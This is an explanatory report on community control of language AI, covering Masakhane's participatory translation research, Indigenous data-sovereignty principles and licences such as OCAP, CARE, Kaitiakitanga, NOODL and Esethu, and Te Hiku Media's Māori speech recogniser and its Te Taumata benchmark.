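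The founders recruited first at the Indaba, local meetups and universities, then through Twitter, conference workshops and the press. They set no entry requirements and gave newcomers no fixed role, so someone who came to get school materials translated could end up training a model. Members talked on Slack, met by video every week, published their notes and voted on the agenda. Those without powerful computers followed a tutorial that ran on Google Colab. Researchers from other continents could join, and many taught modelling while African members taught them about the languages.

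Authorship followed the same principle. Under Masakhane's own rule, *Authorship*, anyone who contributes data, code, results, evaluation or an account of lived experience can be an author of a paper. The first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists the logical symbol ∀ ("for all") as first author to represent the whole community, followed by the individual names in random order. This gave translators and annotators a credit that academic careers depend on and that crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk almost never get.

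By the time of the 2020 translation study, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 46 benchmarks, meaning trained translation models with test scores that later researchers could try to beat. The models translated into 39 African languages, mostly from English. The 33 people who contributed the models chose the languages they cared about, and 16 of those languages were in the "left-behind" category, which has the fewest digital resources.

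Members also created data. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. But most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had produced for missionary purposes, and the test sentences came from it too.

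Eleven members therefore volunteered to check the models on other material, a Covid-19 survey and some TED talks. In ten days they corrected 707 translations in nine languages, often with help from family and friends. The corrections showed that most of the original scores were too high. The model for Dendi, a language with about 257,000 speakers, scored 22.3 on the religious text, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. A team without a Dendi speaker would have had only that score. When a speaker corrected the model's translation of the survey, it scored 0.27 against the corrected version, which means that almost none of the machine's wording had survived.

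Nekoto and colleagues present the study as an experiment on whether participatory research can help translation for languages that researchers elsewhere had ignored. It showed that people without formal training could build and test models in these languages. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that volunteers did better than a paid team of linguists would have.

Masakhane has since gained a foundation, a board and paid staff. Its African Languages Hub has a five-year plan covering more than 50 languages and aims to reach one billion Africans by 2029. Masakhane's earlier backers included the Lacuna Fund and GIZ, the German development agency. TechAfrica News (2026) lists Google.org, the Gates Foundation, and the British and Canadian government development funders FCDO and IDRC as backers of a call for datasets in 50 languages.

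In May 2026 the Hub, the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org launched a programme called LINGUA Africa. The programme offered $50,000 to $250,000 per project, plus credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services (HapaKenya, *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI*, 2026). It received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and selected 26 grantees (Brittle Paper, *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa*, 2026).

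The money pays for work that volunteers could not sustain in their evenings, and it comes through an African organisation. But in 2020 a speaker who wanted a model for her language could join and make one, while a grant applicant must now fit one of three funding categories and be selected by the Hub, which chose about 3% of applicants. The Hub's description of itself covers its managers, targets and areas of work, but not what say the network's members have over them.

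### Who is the community?

In 2020 Masakhane treated whoever turned up as part of the community, which left out most people. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) use Masakhane as one of three case studies in *Power to the People*. They point out that every invitation excludes somebody, typically the worst-off: people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A network that meets on Slack will struggle to reach them. Because contributors picked the languages, most of Africa's 2,144 living languages got no benchmark.

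The word "community" can refer to different groups. An essay for Chatham House, the London policy institute, praises a 2021 Indaba challenge in which more than 350 "community volunteers" helped to search for drugs against leishmaniasis, a disease of poverty. The community here is Africa's AI researchers and developers, which is a different community from the patients.

Outsiders have chosen a community's spokesmen before. Birhane and colleagues note that in the 1920s the British empire ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their participation. A company can do the same on a small scale by finding one agreeable elder or non-profit.

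Community control can still be meaningful when a community's boundary is arbitrary. Electoral rolls have arbitrary boundaries too, and people still prefer voting to having someone choose for them. It matters more who draws the boundary and whether those left out can contest it than whether it is arbitrary. Open membership took the decision about who belongs away from project leads, who made that decision in nine out of ten of the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined.

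Members also disagree, sometimes about questions that have to be decided to build or test a model. Masakhane's Igbo and Yoruba models had about 415,000 training examples each and similar scores on the religious text, but on the Covid-19 survey the Igbo evaluator made 0.85 corrections per word and the Yoruba evaluator made 0.09. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects. The training text and the model's output mixed dialects, and the evaluator had to choose one. A single volunteer therefore decided what counted as correct Igbo for the test, though they had not sought that role.

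Anthropic's exercise handled disagreement by keeping the principles with broad support and dropping the contentious ones, such as whether a chatbot should put individual or collective good first. Small projects have better options, because a group that loses a vote on which dialect to use can build a second model for its own. Masakhane's members could also raise objections and vote on what to discuss. These options work less well when a decision can't be split. If half a village wants to publish its elders' stories and half doesn't, publication permanently overrides the half that objected. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide such differences of power, but none of their three cases shows how a dispute was resolved, and there is little evidence on how projects resolve them.

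Volunteers and experts can also stand in for everybody else. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects and interviewed five researchers, all of whom had relied heavily on personal networks to find partners. One said that researchers who stay "too close to home" end up talking to people with the same interests. Another had left out a group because reaching it might have added years to the study, but regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Kim and colleagues also chose interviewees from among researchers they knew, and did not interview community groups.

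The usual defence of people who stand in for a community is that they know things outsiders don't, and the Dendi result supports it. But this knowledge doesn't give them authority to act for the community. A fluent speaker is well placed to judge a translation, so competent volunteers are enough for that work. Her fluency gives her no right to license her neighbours' recordings, though. Licensing them requires some form of mandate, such as one from an election, a vote of members or a body that people already accept, and a way to withdraw it.

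Even a proper mandate may not cover uses that nobody foresaw. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, told Communications of the ACM that people might consent to the use of their data for an algorithm that recognises darker-skinned women, and someone could later use it in racist or sexist ways. Masakhane put its datasets and models online for anyone to use. Birhane and colleagues pointed out that companies with more computing power could take them, profit from them and become the recognised authorities on African languages. The paper's seven authors had experience of such companies, since six worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind and the other was an intern there.

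*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them. The paper argues that as systems grow, more people are in this position, and that nobody can ask each of them about every new use.

Some unforeseen uses are good. The missionaries whose texts trained Masakhane's models did not have a pandemic survey in mind, and consent limited to religious purposes would have ruled it out. A community can keep a body that decides on new requests as they come, as MIDATA's patient members do, instead of relying on one signature to cover every use. This works only while the body controls access, because it cannot recall files that strangers have already downloaded. The community therefore has to keep some control from the start, for example through a licence or data trust.

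### Telling control from consultation

The number of people who came to the workshops says little. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), an article on AI in public space, participation is a distribution of power and has no necessary connection with the size of the audience. Mushkani's minimum for a credible record is more useful. It should give the stage at which people took part, which groups they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. An outsider could look for the following:

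- Somebody has refused something. The most convincing evidence is a plan that the organisers wanted and participants stopped.
- People came in before the team had settled on AI, or at least before it had chosen the problem.
- Participants picked their own representatives and can replace them.
- Their powers are in writing. *The urban right to AI* suggests rights to audit a system and agreed triggers that pause it.
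- Some of the budget is theirs to spend, and the project pays them for their time.
- The tool can survive the departure of the experts. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that partner organisations were no longer using the algorithms they had handed over.

A young project may fail the first test only because nobody has yet had a reason to refuse. A community may also have legitimate reasons to keep its internal arguments private, though it can still publish its rules.

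In 2020, Masakhane did well on most of these. Members voted on the agenda, chose the languages and learned to build the models themselves, though there was little money to control. The evidence on the Hub is more mixed. Kathleen Siminyu, who co-wrote the 2020 study, chairs the board of the Masakhane Research Foundation, which anchors the Hub. The Hub's director, Chenai Chair, has led projects at two international bodies, the Mozilla Foundation and the World Wide Web Foundation, and at Research ICT Africa. An outsider would still need to know whether the members elect the board, and whether they could turn down a grant from Google or Microsoft if they disliked the terms.

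## How can a community control the data that trains a model?

Even representatives with a proper mandate need rules to enforce, because once a recording leaves a community, anyone with a copy can train a model on it. Data governance is the rules and bodies that determine who may collect, use, share or sell data, and on what terms. Indigenous peoples have done much of the thinking about it, because governments and researchers were collecting data about them long before anyone trained a language model. Indigenous data sovereignty is their claim to authority over data about themselves, their languages and their knowledge.

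### Principles

The FAIR principles, published in 2016, are a common starting point for sharing scientific data. The principles are that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (possible to combine with other data) and reusable. These are all properties of the files, so a survey of a tribe's health could satisfy all four without the tribe knowing that the survey existed. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises FAIR for ignoring power differences and historical context.

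Canada's First Nations set out principles for controlling their data 18 years before FAIR. In 1998 the steering committee of a national health survey agreed on ownership, control and access, and soon added possession to make OCAP. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, defines them. A community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It controls research about itself from start to finish, and has access to data about itself wherever they are held. Possession means physical control of the data, and the Centre calls it the mechanism "by which ownership can be asserted and protected". Possession matters a great deal for AI because a developer needs only a copy of the data to train a model.

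The Centre lists the studies that made First Nations wary, including a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. Scientists then used the tribe's blood samples for other research that it had not agreed to. Dozens of Canadian communities have since applied OCAP by passing their own privacy laws, setting up research review committees and signing data-sharing agreements. The Centre registered the acronym as a trademark after finding that researchers were misrepresenting the principles. This gives it an enforceable right in the word OCAP, but it points out that Western law recognises no community right in the information itself.

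The CARE principles extended this thinking beyond Canada. In 2018 Indigenous academics and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, and compared Indigenous frameworks with mainstream ones. They concluded that the mainstream frameworks dealt well enough with the data but had little about people and purpose. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, published the result:

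- Collective benefit: data should help Indigenous peoples to develop, govern themselves and get fair outcomes.
- Authority to control: Indigenous nations and communities set the protocols, including for data that outsiders hold.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data build respectful relationships with those it came from, and invest in their skills.
- Ethics: Indigenous people judge the benefits, the harms and the possible future uses by their own values.

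Carroll and colleagues want data stewards to follow both FAIR and CARE, which is possible in principle. FAIR does not require data to be open to everybody, so a dataset behind a request form can still count as accessible if the conditions are clear. Following both becomes difficult when an institution applies one open-access rule to everything it holds. In 2019, before releasing its collections openly, the Smithsonian Institution tried to avoid this by setting apart material that a community may reserve for certain clans or for people with the right knowledge. Outsiders don't have to do the same, because CARE is guidance and carries no penalty.

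In New Zealand the claim has a firmer political base. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) traces it to the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which upholds Māori authority over taonga, or treasures. The Māori data sovereignty network and the national forum of tribal leaders count data as taonga. The right belongs to a group, unlike the rights in European-style privacy law. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori scholar who has written a version of the principles, says the group's rights sometimes override an individual's. His definition of Māori data includes anything that comes from Māori, describes them or their environment, or may affect them, which could cover most of the data the New Zealand government holds.

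Sovereignty in this sense also means getting data back. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used the Te Whata platform to see vaccination rates and decide which neighbourhoods to visit. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes a technical lead for the tribal leaders' data group as saying that their aim was "really not about restriction".

In *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai*, King, Paki Paki and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on putting Māori data sovereignty into practice. From 2,413 records they kept 32 texts, in which they found 21 Māori concepts and practices. Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) came up most often, followed by rangatiratanga (authority) and whakapapa (genealogy). The texts had less about the priorities of young Māori, disabled Māori and takatāpui (Māori of diverse sexualities and genders). Because the review counts concepts in texts,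 it can't show how many agencies or companies now handle data differently.

### Licences based on guardianship

Te Hiku Media wrote the idea of guardianship into a legal text, the Kaitiakitanga licence, because it was building speech tools from its archive of Māori recordings. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand own the broadcaster collectively, through trustees, and a 2013 meeting of elders and other native speakers set its digital direction, so the licence has at least a recognisable body behind it. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku describes itself as the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner. It does not release them openly and handles requests case by case under tikanga, Māori customs and protocols.

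The terms vary by tool. Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes speech on the user's phone, and nothing leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recording and the scores the app gave it. Te Hiku may then use the recording only for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language.

Kaituhi transcribes audio, and people who upload material keep guardianship of it. But using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models is "in direct violation" of Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*. Without that clause, a company could run hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts.

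Other developers can connect their software to Te Hiku's tools through an interface called the Papa Reo API. Kukutai reports that they must first sign a legally binding agreement that prohibits surveillance, tracking, building Māori text or speech collections, mining Māori data and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* gives the reason: by simply opening access, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

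The licence controls use more by purpose than by price. Te Hiku promises that any benefit will flow back to the source of the data, but the published terms contain no scale of fees. Te Hiku also calls it a living licence and reserves the right to change it. That freedom is useful to a guardian with duties to future generations, but it makes the terms less predictable for a business deciding whether to build a product on the tools.

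Deciding case by case also takes time that a small broadcaster lacks. Te Hiku Media said in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) that it could not answer every request and would give priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters. Other groups need its approval even to reuse the licence text.

Taiuru's own licences require less of the guardian. *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adapts Te Hiku's text into a general Māori licence and five more, for tribes (iwi), clans (hapū), community meeting grounds and their councils (marae and rūnanga), Māori organisations and extended families (whānau). Taiuru added the five because he thinks "Māori" is the wrong unit for a licence. Tribes are autonomous, most do not elect representatives, and nobody can speak for all of them. He also objects that New Zealand law lets people claim to be Māori without proof.

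The six licences have nearly identical terms. Guardianship stays with the group, and others may use and share the data for free if they attach the licence. They may not sell the data or use them commercially, and this ban also covers Māori businesses. The terms are more open than Te Hiku's in that outsiders don't need to ask permission, but they give companies no way to pay for commercial use. They also don't define "commercial purposes", so it is unclear whether a university could train a model on the data and publish it for everyone, including companies. The licences have no procedure for withdrawing permission, although Taiuru's principles include a right to request the removal of harmful data.

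Some communities use labels instead of licences. Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags on cultural material in public collections that give the community's conditions for access and use. The Passamaquoddy tribe of north-eastern North America has applied them to wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai acknowledges that nobody can enforce a label in court. Labels suit material that somebody else has held for a century, where the community has no copyright to license and must rely on the institution's willingness to follow its conditions.

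### Licences with two tiers

Two African licences keep the data open to most people but require more from richer users. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed one of them, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), with colleagues at several African research groups. Nwulite Obodo is Igbo for raising, reviving and building the community. NOODL builds on the standard licences of Creative Commons, a non-profit whose terms cover much of the writing and pictures shared freely on the web. According to Open Future's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, users in the Global South get permissive open terms, while users in high-income countries must give something back.

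Tarkowski's full report (2026) describes NOODL as "a single license applied to a single dataset". CIPIT's *NOODL*, a page from the Kenyan research centre that hosts the project, reports its use at Maseno University in 2025 for material in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Tarkowski thinks the licence matters as an experiment however many users it has. That may be right, but the central question is still whether a well-resourced company will accept the terms or go elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report, and some of its projects also supported the licence.

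Lelapa AI, a South African company, built the Esethu framework on a similar principle and published it with a dataset. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow the process from recording to billing.

IsiXhosa has about 8 million native speakers in South Africa and another 11 million who speak it as a second language, but all the publicly available speech data came to about 61 hours. Lelapa and Way With Words, a transcription company, took articles from a government magazine called Vuk'uzenzele and cut them into passages of 90 to 120 words, short enough to read aloud from a phone. They looked for readers through the networks of existing transcription contractors and an open form.

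Lelapa released the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset under its own Esethu licence. Eight native speakers each sent a sample, which the team checked for background noise, fluency and pace. The speakers then recorded themselves reading on phones, laptops or headsets and sent in the files. The team gave each speaker a number and linked it to details such as age range, education and birthplace.

Suppose three users now want the data. A doctoral student in Manchester can use it for research and a start-up in Johannesburg can build a commercial voice service on it, both without paying. A Berlin company that wants to build the same kind of service must buy a licence. The licence requires the fee to pay for more isiXhosa data, which a local partner collects by hiring speakers and transcribers. The original eight receive no royalty and gain directly only if the partner hires them again.

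The Berlin company is imaginary, and so far the revenue is too. Rajab and colleagues give a projection in which reinvested fees expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers. It starts from monthly income equal to 1% of what the original dataset cost, and that income grows by 20% a quarter. Over four quarters this comes to:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16%

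A year's fees would cover about 16% of the original cost, which would buy fewer than two more hours of recordings if the first ten cost the full amount. To reach 893 hours, recording would have to become more than 500 times cheaper, or income would have to be far larger than the stated starting point. Any fee would pay for more data, but these figures don't support the projected growth curve.

The two licences also give favourable terms to different groups. A Brazilian start-up would pay under Esethu, which exempts only African businesses, but would get the open terms under NOODL. Geography is a rough measure of power, so under Esethu a large South African bank pays nothing while a struggling cooperative in Wales pays. Te Hiku Media itself, in high-income New Zealand, would seem to belong in NOODL's more demanding tier. Any tiered licence also has to specify what happens when a multinational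 applies through its Nairobi office, or buys a Johannesburg start-up along with its models.

### A marketplace and a cooperative

A community without a lawyer can now choose from ready-made terms for the use of its data. Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, hosts datasets for the groups that made them. It grew out of Common Voice, Mozilla's open speech collection, which has had more than half a million contributors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), some of the communities that contributed began to ask who gained when large AI companies used their recordings. Others were happy to stay fully open.

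The group that uploads a dataset sets the terms for its use. It can share the data openly, ask for credit, restrict use to research or education, limit use to certain regions or charge money. It can also approve or reject each request. If it charges, it keeps the full price, and the downloader pays Mozilla's platform a separate fee. By June 2026 the collective had hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, from Cameroon, and newspapers in Romansh, from Switzerland. But the system for setting prices and paying contributors was still forthcoming, and the Mozilla Foundation was supporting the operation with a $10 million commitment. This account relies on an interview with the collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong.

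The best evidence that a large company will negotiate comes from Pakistan. *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, a blog post about a report by Rina Chandran in Rest of World, describes voice data that Meesum Alam gathered for 39 at-risk languages. The communities made the data free for research and other non-commercial use but required technology companies to agree terms, which Meta did. The post doesn't give the terms or mention any sum, so the case shows that this requirement can get a large company to negotiate, but not what the company will pay.

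MIDATA, the Swiss health cooperative, lets each patient decide whether to share their records. Individual consent suits medical records, which mostly concern one person, better than it suits a language. A developer can get language data from one willing fluent speaker even if thousands of others would refuse. MIDATA also has a legal advantage, because its members' records are personal data and privacy law gives each member rights over them, including the right to withdraw consent. By contrast, Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

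| Instrument | Who decides | Commercial use | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku Media, for five tribes | By agreement, for approved purposes | Te Hiku's own apps and tools |
| Taiuru's licences | The tribe, clan, family or other group | None | Model texts for others to adopt |
| NOODL | The dataset's provider | Open terms in the Global South; others give something back | One dataset |
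| Esethu | Lelapa AI, for the isiXhosa dataset | Free for African firms; others pay | One dataset of read speech |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The group that uploads the data | Whatever the group chooses | Hundreds of datasets |
| MIDATA | Each patient | Depends on patients' consent | Health research |

Nesta, the British innovation foundation, says that data collectives have "a long history of being tomorrow's next big thing". The table is consistent with this. The instruments with the most carefully considered terms cover very little data. The one that covers many datasets lets its members make their data fully open, so we can't infer from its size how much demand there is for control.

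### Does a licence bind anyone?

A licence matters only to someone who needs permission. Creative Commons states in its guidance that if an exception to copyright already allows a use, that use "is not regulated by the license". NOODL starts from the same kind of licence, so this limit may apply to it too.

Many countries have such exceptions for text and data mining, the copying of works so that a computer can analyse them. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two. The first lets research organisations mine anything they can lawfully access, and contracts cannot remove that right. The second lets everyone else, including companies, mine works unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. The EU's AI Act assumes that the second exception can cover training a general model. Japan's exception has no such opt-out, though it excludes uses that unreasonably harm the rightsholder.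 In the United States, courts decide case by case whether a use counts as fair use.

If the isiXhosa recordings were on a public page with no reservation, the Berlin company could argue that it needed no licence and owed no fee. A clear, machine-readable reservation removes that argument in Europe, so any tiered licence ought to include one. A European research institute could still mine the recordings. This matters little under a tiered licence, which lets researchers in anyway, unless the institute then publishes a model that anyone may download, because a company could use that model without using the dataset.

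Copyright protects recordings and texts, but nobody holds a copyright in a language. If a community turns a company away, the company can hire a few speakers and make its own recordings. The community may feel just as wronged, but it will have no licence to enforce for those recordings.

Contracts can require things that copyright law does not. A developer who signs Te Hiku's agreement and then builds a surveillance tool with the data has breached it, even if the law allows data mining. But a contract binds only those who signed it. If a signatory leaks the files, Te Hiku has a claim against the signatory, but perhaps none against a stranger who trains a model on them.

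To enforce its terms, a community has to detect that its data was used and then pay for lawyers. Detection is hard because developers disclose little about their training data, and a few hours of speech among millions leave no obvious trace in a finished model. Kukutai's survey of Māori projects describes licences, signed agreements and labels, but no case in which a court upheld any of them. She concludes that, without a Māori data sovereignty law, the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

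This is why the First Nations committee's late addition, possession, deserves more weight than the wording of any licence. Te Hiku keeps the recordings on its own systems, so it can refuse a request without going to court. It can also cut off a partner that misuses an online tool. A community has neither power over a dataset that anyone may download, even under careful terms. Groups that want control have good reason to let outsiders query a system, or to approve downloads one by one, before they consider publishing files.

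Some Māori communities are starting by trying to recover data that others took long ago. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre in the Wairarapa region, are working out how to bring back information about their land and water and host it on their own ground. Repatriation gives them a copy and a say in what happens next, but it does not remove the copies held elsewhere.

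### Openness against control

Supporters of open release argue that when data is scarce, restricting access slows people down. With only 61 public hours of isiXhosa, the person affected may be a student in the Eastern Cape. Masakhane's volunteers could build their translation models largely because they could download the missionary texts without negotiating with anybody. In November 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began a joint campaign to promote open knowledge as critical digital infrastructure that needs matching investment (Open Knowledge Foundation, *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

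Restricting access to a community's data may also further marginalise its culture, according to the blog post on data collectives. If most people use a few general models and a language is missing from all of them, that language loses one more place where people might use it. The post's author also suspects that communities tend to overestimate what their data are worth.

Tarkowski answers that equal terms favour the strongest user, and that speed adds to the advantage. A multinational can combine the local data with everything else it holds, then reach African users before any local firm does and close the market to the people who made the data. Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025), who all work for Te Hiku, go further in *Kaitiaki* and argue that open data harms the development of Indigenous language tools.

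Software developers faced this problem earlier. Some free software licences oblige anyone who distributes a modified program to share the changes. Companies avoided this duty by running modified programs on their own servers without distributing them, so developers wrote a new licence that covered this use too. Open communities have long added restrictions to protect sharing, which is a fair reply to those who regard NOODL as a betrayal of openness. But the software licence applied the same duty to everyone. Charging users according to where they live is a bigger step, and gives up the simplicity that made open licences easy to use. Creative Commons has taken up the African criticism and asks how openness must change to remain just.

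The two sides partly disagree about what happens to the speakers. Nearly everyone who speaks Māori also speaks English, so they can still use a chatbot that handles Māori badly. The harm is to the language itself, and Te Hiku can reasonably judge that a poor commercial version would be worse than none. But a farmer who speaks only isiXhosa can't use a tool that explains medicine labels if it doesn't support his language, so a delay in the name of sovereignty harms him directly. The case for open release, or at least for very cheap terms, is therefore stronger where many speakers have no second language.

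Bargaining power also varies. Gating data earns money or concessions only if the data are hard to replace and somebody wants them. Te Hiku's recordings met both conditions. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that several large companies tried to buy the rights. Ten hours of people reading a government magazine are much easier to replace. Companies may never ask for data in a language with a few hundred speakers, in which case gating the data loses no sales but earns nothing either. Lewis-Jong hopes that Mozilla Data Collective will encourage collective bargaining, which might help, because a buyer can do without one small dataset more easily than it can do without datasets in 300 languages.

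Restricting access to a dataset at first is the more cautious choice, because a community can open it later but can't take it back once it is published. A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for those who received the material under it, and nobody can remove a recording from a model that has already learned from it. Restricting access later also doesn't affect copies that companies have already scraped from the open web. Once material is public, the community's control is mostly limited to deciding what to do with future recordings.

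Withholding all data has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Rajab and colleagues mention a Namibian project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations but could not release them, because it lacked a licence that would benefit the people who created the data. This kept the sentences from being exploited, but it also kept anyone outside the project from using them. A tiered licence is better than that, even if no company ever pays.

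Many communities can set different rules for different kinds of data. The magazine articles in the isiXhosa dataset were already public, so releasing a recording of someone reading them reveals the speaker's voice but no private information. An elder's account of a burial site may contain knowledge that the community wants to keep private. A group could publish the article recordings, require a request form for everyday conversation, and keep accounts like the elder's for its own members.

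Protecting data can also shut out a community's own members. Te Hiku warns that fear of exploitation sometimes leads people to withhold knowledge from their own community, which stops it from passing to the next generation. About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the Far North and could not easily visit an archive there. In 2014 Te Hiku put its collection on its own website, where they could watch and listen, while keeping control of the underlying data.

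## What have the Māori speech projects built, and how well do they work?

By 2017, Te Hiku Media, the charitable Far North broadcaster, had put recordings online, but nobody could search thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. Its archive includes interviews from the Māori language hour, a radio segment that put native-speaking elders on air mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. Transcribing by hand proved slow and expensive, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku and Dragonfly Data Science, a local technology company, therefore started a project called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori") to automate transcription.

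### Building the recogniser

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Few existed for Māori, so Te Hiku asked people to read sentences into an app. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings within ten days. The recordings totalled 310 hours, an average of less than six seconds each. Te Hiku promised contributors that they would still own their audio. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have managed it.

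Accounts of the collection differ a little. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023), a University of Auckland study with two co-authors from Te Hiku, reports 400 hours from 2,200 speakers, who read 5,000 different sentences. Dozens of people must therefore have read each sentence, which helps a model learn how voices vary but is less useful for teaching it vocabulary. Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

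*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 paper by Duncan, Leoni and three other Te Hiku staff members, describes the team's speech recognisers. The first used Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech and was trained on nearly 400 hours of labelled audio. DeepSpeech processes a recording in order, carrying forward information from the audio it has just processed. The team later moved to Conformer, a newer design in a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. Conformer combines one mechanism for short patterns such as syllables with another that relates distant parts of a sentence. The team trained this model from scratch on its own data, in both Māori and New Zealand English, because Māori speakers often switch between the two.

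Te Hiku trained its speech recogniser from scratch, which is unusual for a small organisation. Because the recogniser has no base model, it was not trained on speech that a large company gathered without asking. Training from scratch also takes a lot of data. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training set grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. One person transcribed each recording, a senior language expert reviewed the transcript, and the two discussed passages that were hard to make out. Nine of the 11 people on the project were Indigenous.

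Te Hiku's model has about 120 million parameters, against 1,550 million for OpenAI's Whisper and 1,000 million for MMS, Meta's multilingual speech model. The difference in size has a lot to do with scope, since Whisper handles dozens of languages and Te Hiku's model handles two.

### A better score and a worse model

Leoni and colleagues describe one update in detail. The recogniser often lost text when a second person started talking, a serious fault in an archive full of interviews. The team measured the problem on an hour of radio news, where speakers change frequently. They then made extra training examples by joining clips of different people end to end. The new model lost less text and had a lower error rate.

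The language specialists then read the transcripts and found that the new model, despite its better score, no longer reliably recognised the accent of the people who owned it. Native speakers in the far north commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling does not change. Earlier models had handled this, but the new one sometimes split such words and dropped the "w", turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

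The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, in which an "h" sound generally goes with a written "h". They added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech. The fault went away, and the error rate fell further. Te Hiku had held the model back until then. The specialists also noticed that the model confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, but they would have released it with that fault because either word gives a grammatical result.

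A team that looked only at the average would probably have released the broken version. This is good evidence that giving language specialists a veto can improve a product as well as make it more legitimate, though the only account comes from the people who ran the process.

### A test of their own

The episode also raises the question of what to measure. The usual public test is FLEURS, a set of recordings in 102 languages. In them, people read aloud English sentences from Wikipedia that were translated into each language.

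Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work, and it did badly. They found grammatical errors typical of beginners and intermediate learners, and misplaced macrons, the lines that mark long vowels. The translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. The text mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Two of the four readers pronounced the language poorly, and some written sentences did not match what the reader said. An accurate speech recogniser loses marks on such a test when it correctly transcribes speech that differs from the written sentence.

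Te Hiku built a replacement, Te Taumata, from its archive. It has about ten and a half hours of speech, mostly interviews and conversation, in which people interrupt each other and give one-word answers.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS, Māori part |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

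The part of Te Taumata that matters most to Te Hiku, Native Sound, uses speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger people who learned Māori as children, adults who learned it later, speakers who mix languages, and New Zealand English. Of the 37 speakers, eight are included for their English, and Native Sound has only four, the same number as the Māori part of FLEURS.

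Since the first version, the recogniser's word error rate on the elders' speech in Te Taumata has fallen from 27% to 10%, while its performance on FLEURS has steadily worsened.

Duncan and colleagues put this down to the lack of native speech in FLEURS, and see it as further proof that the test is unfit for their purpose. That is probably part of it. But the gains on Native Sound also came with slight losses on two parts of Te Taumata itself, the younger first-language speakers and the bilingual recordings. The model was specialising, and a better test would also have shown some loss. Te Hiku considers the loss acceptable because its main aim is to restore the native sound, though by its own account the people most likely to use the tools are learners and younger speakers.

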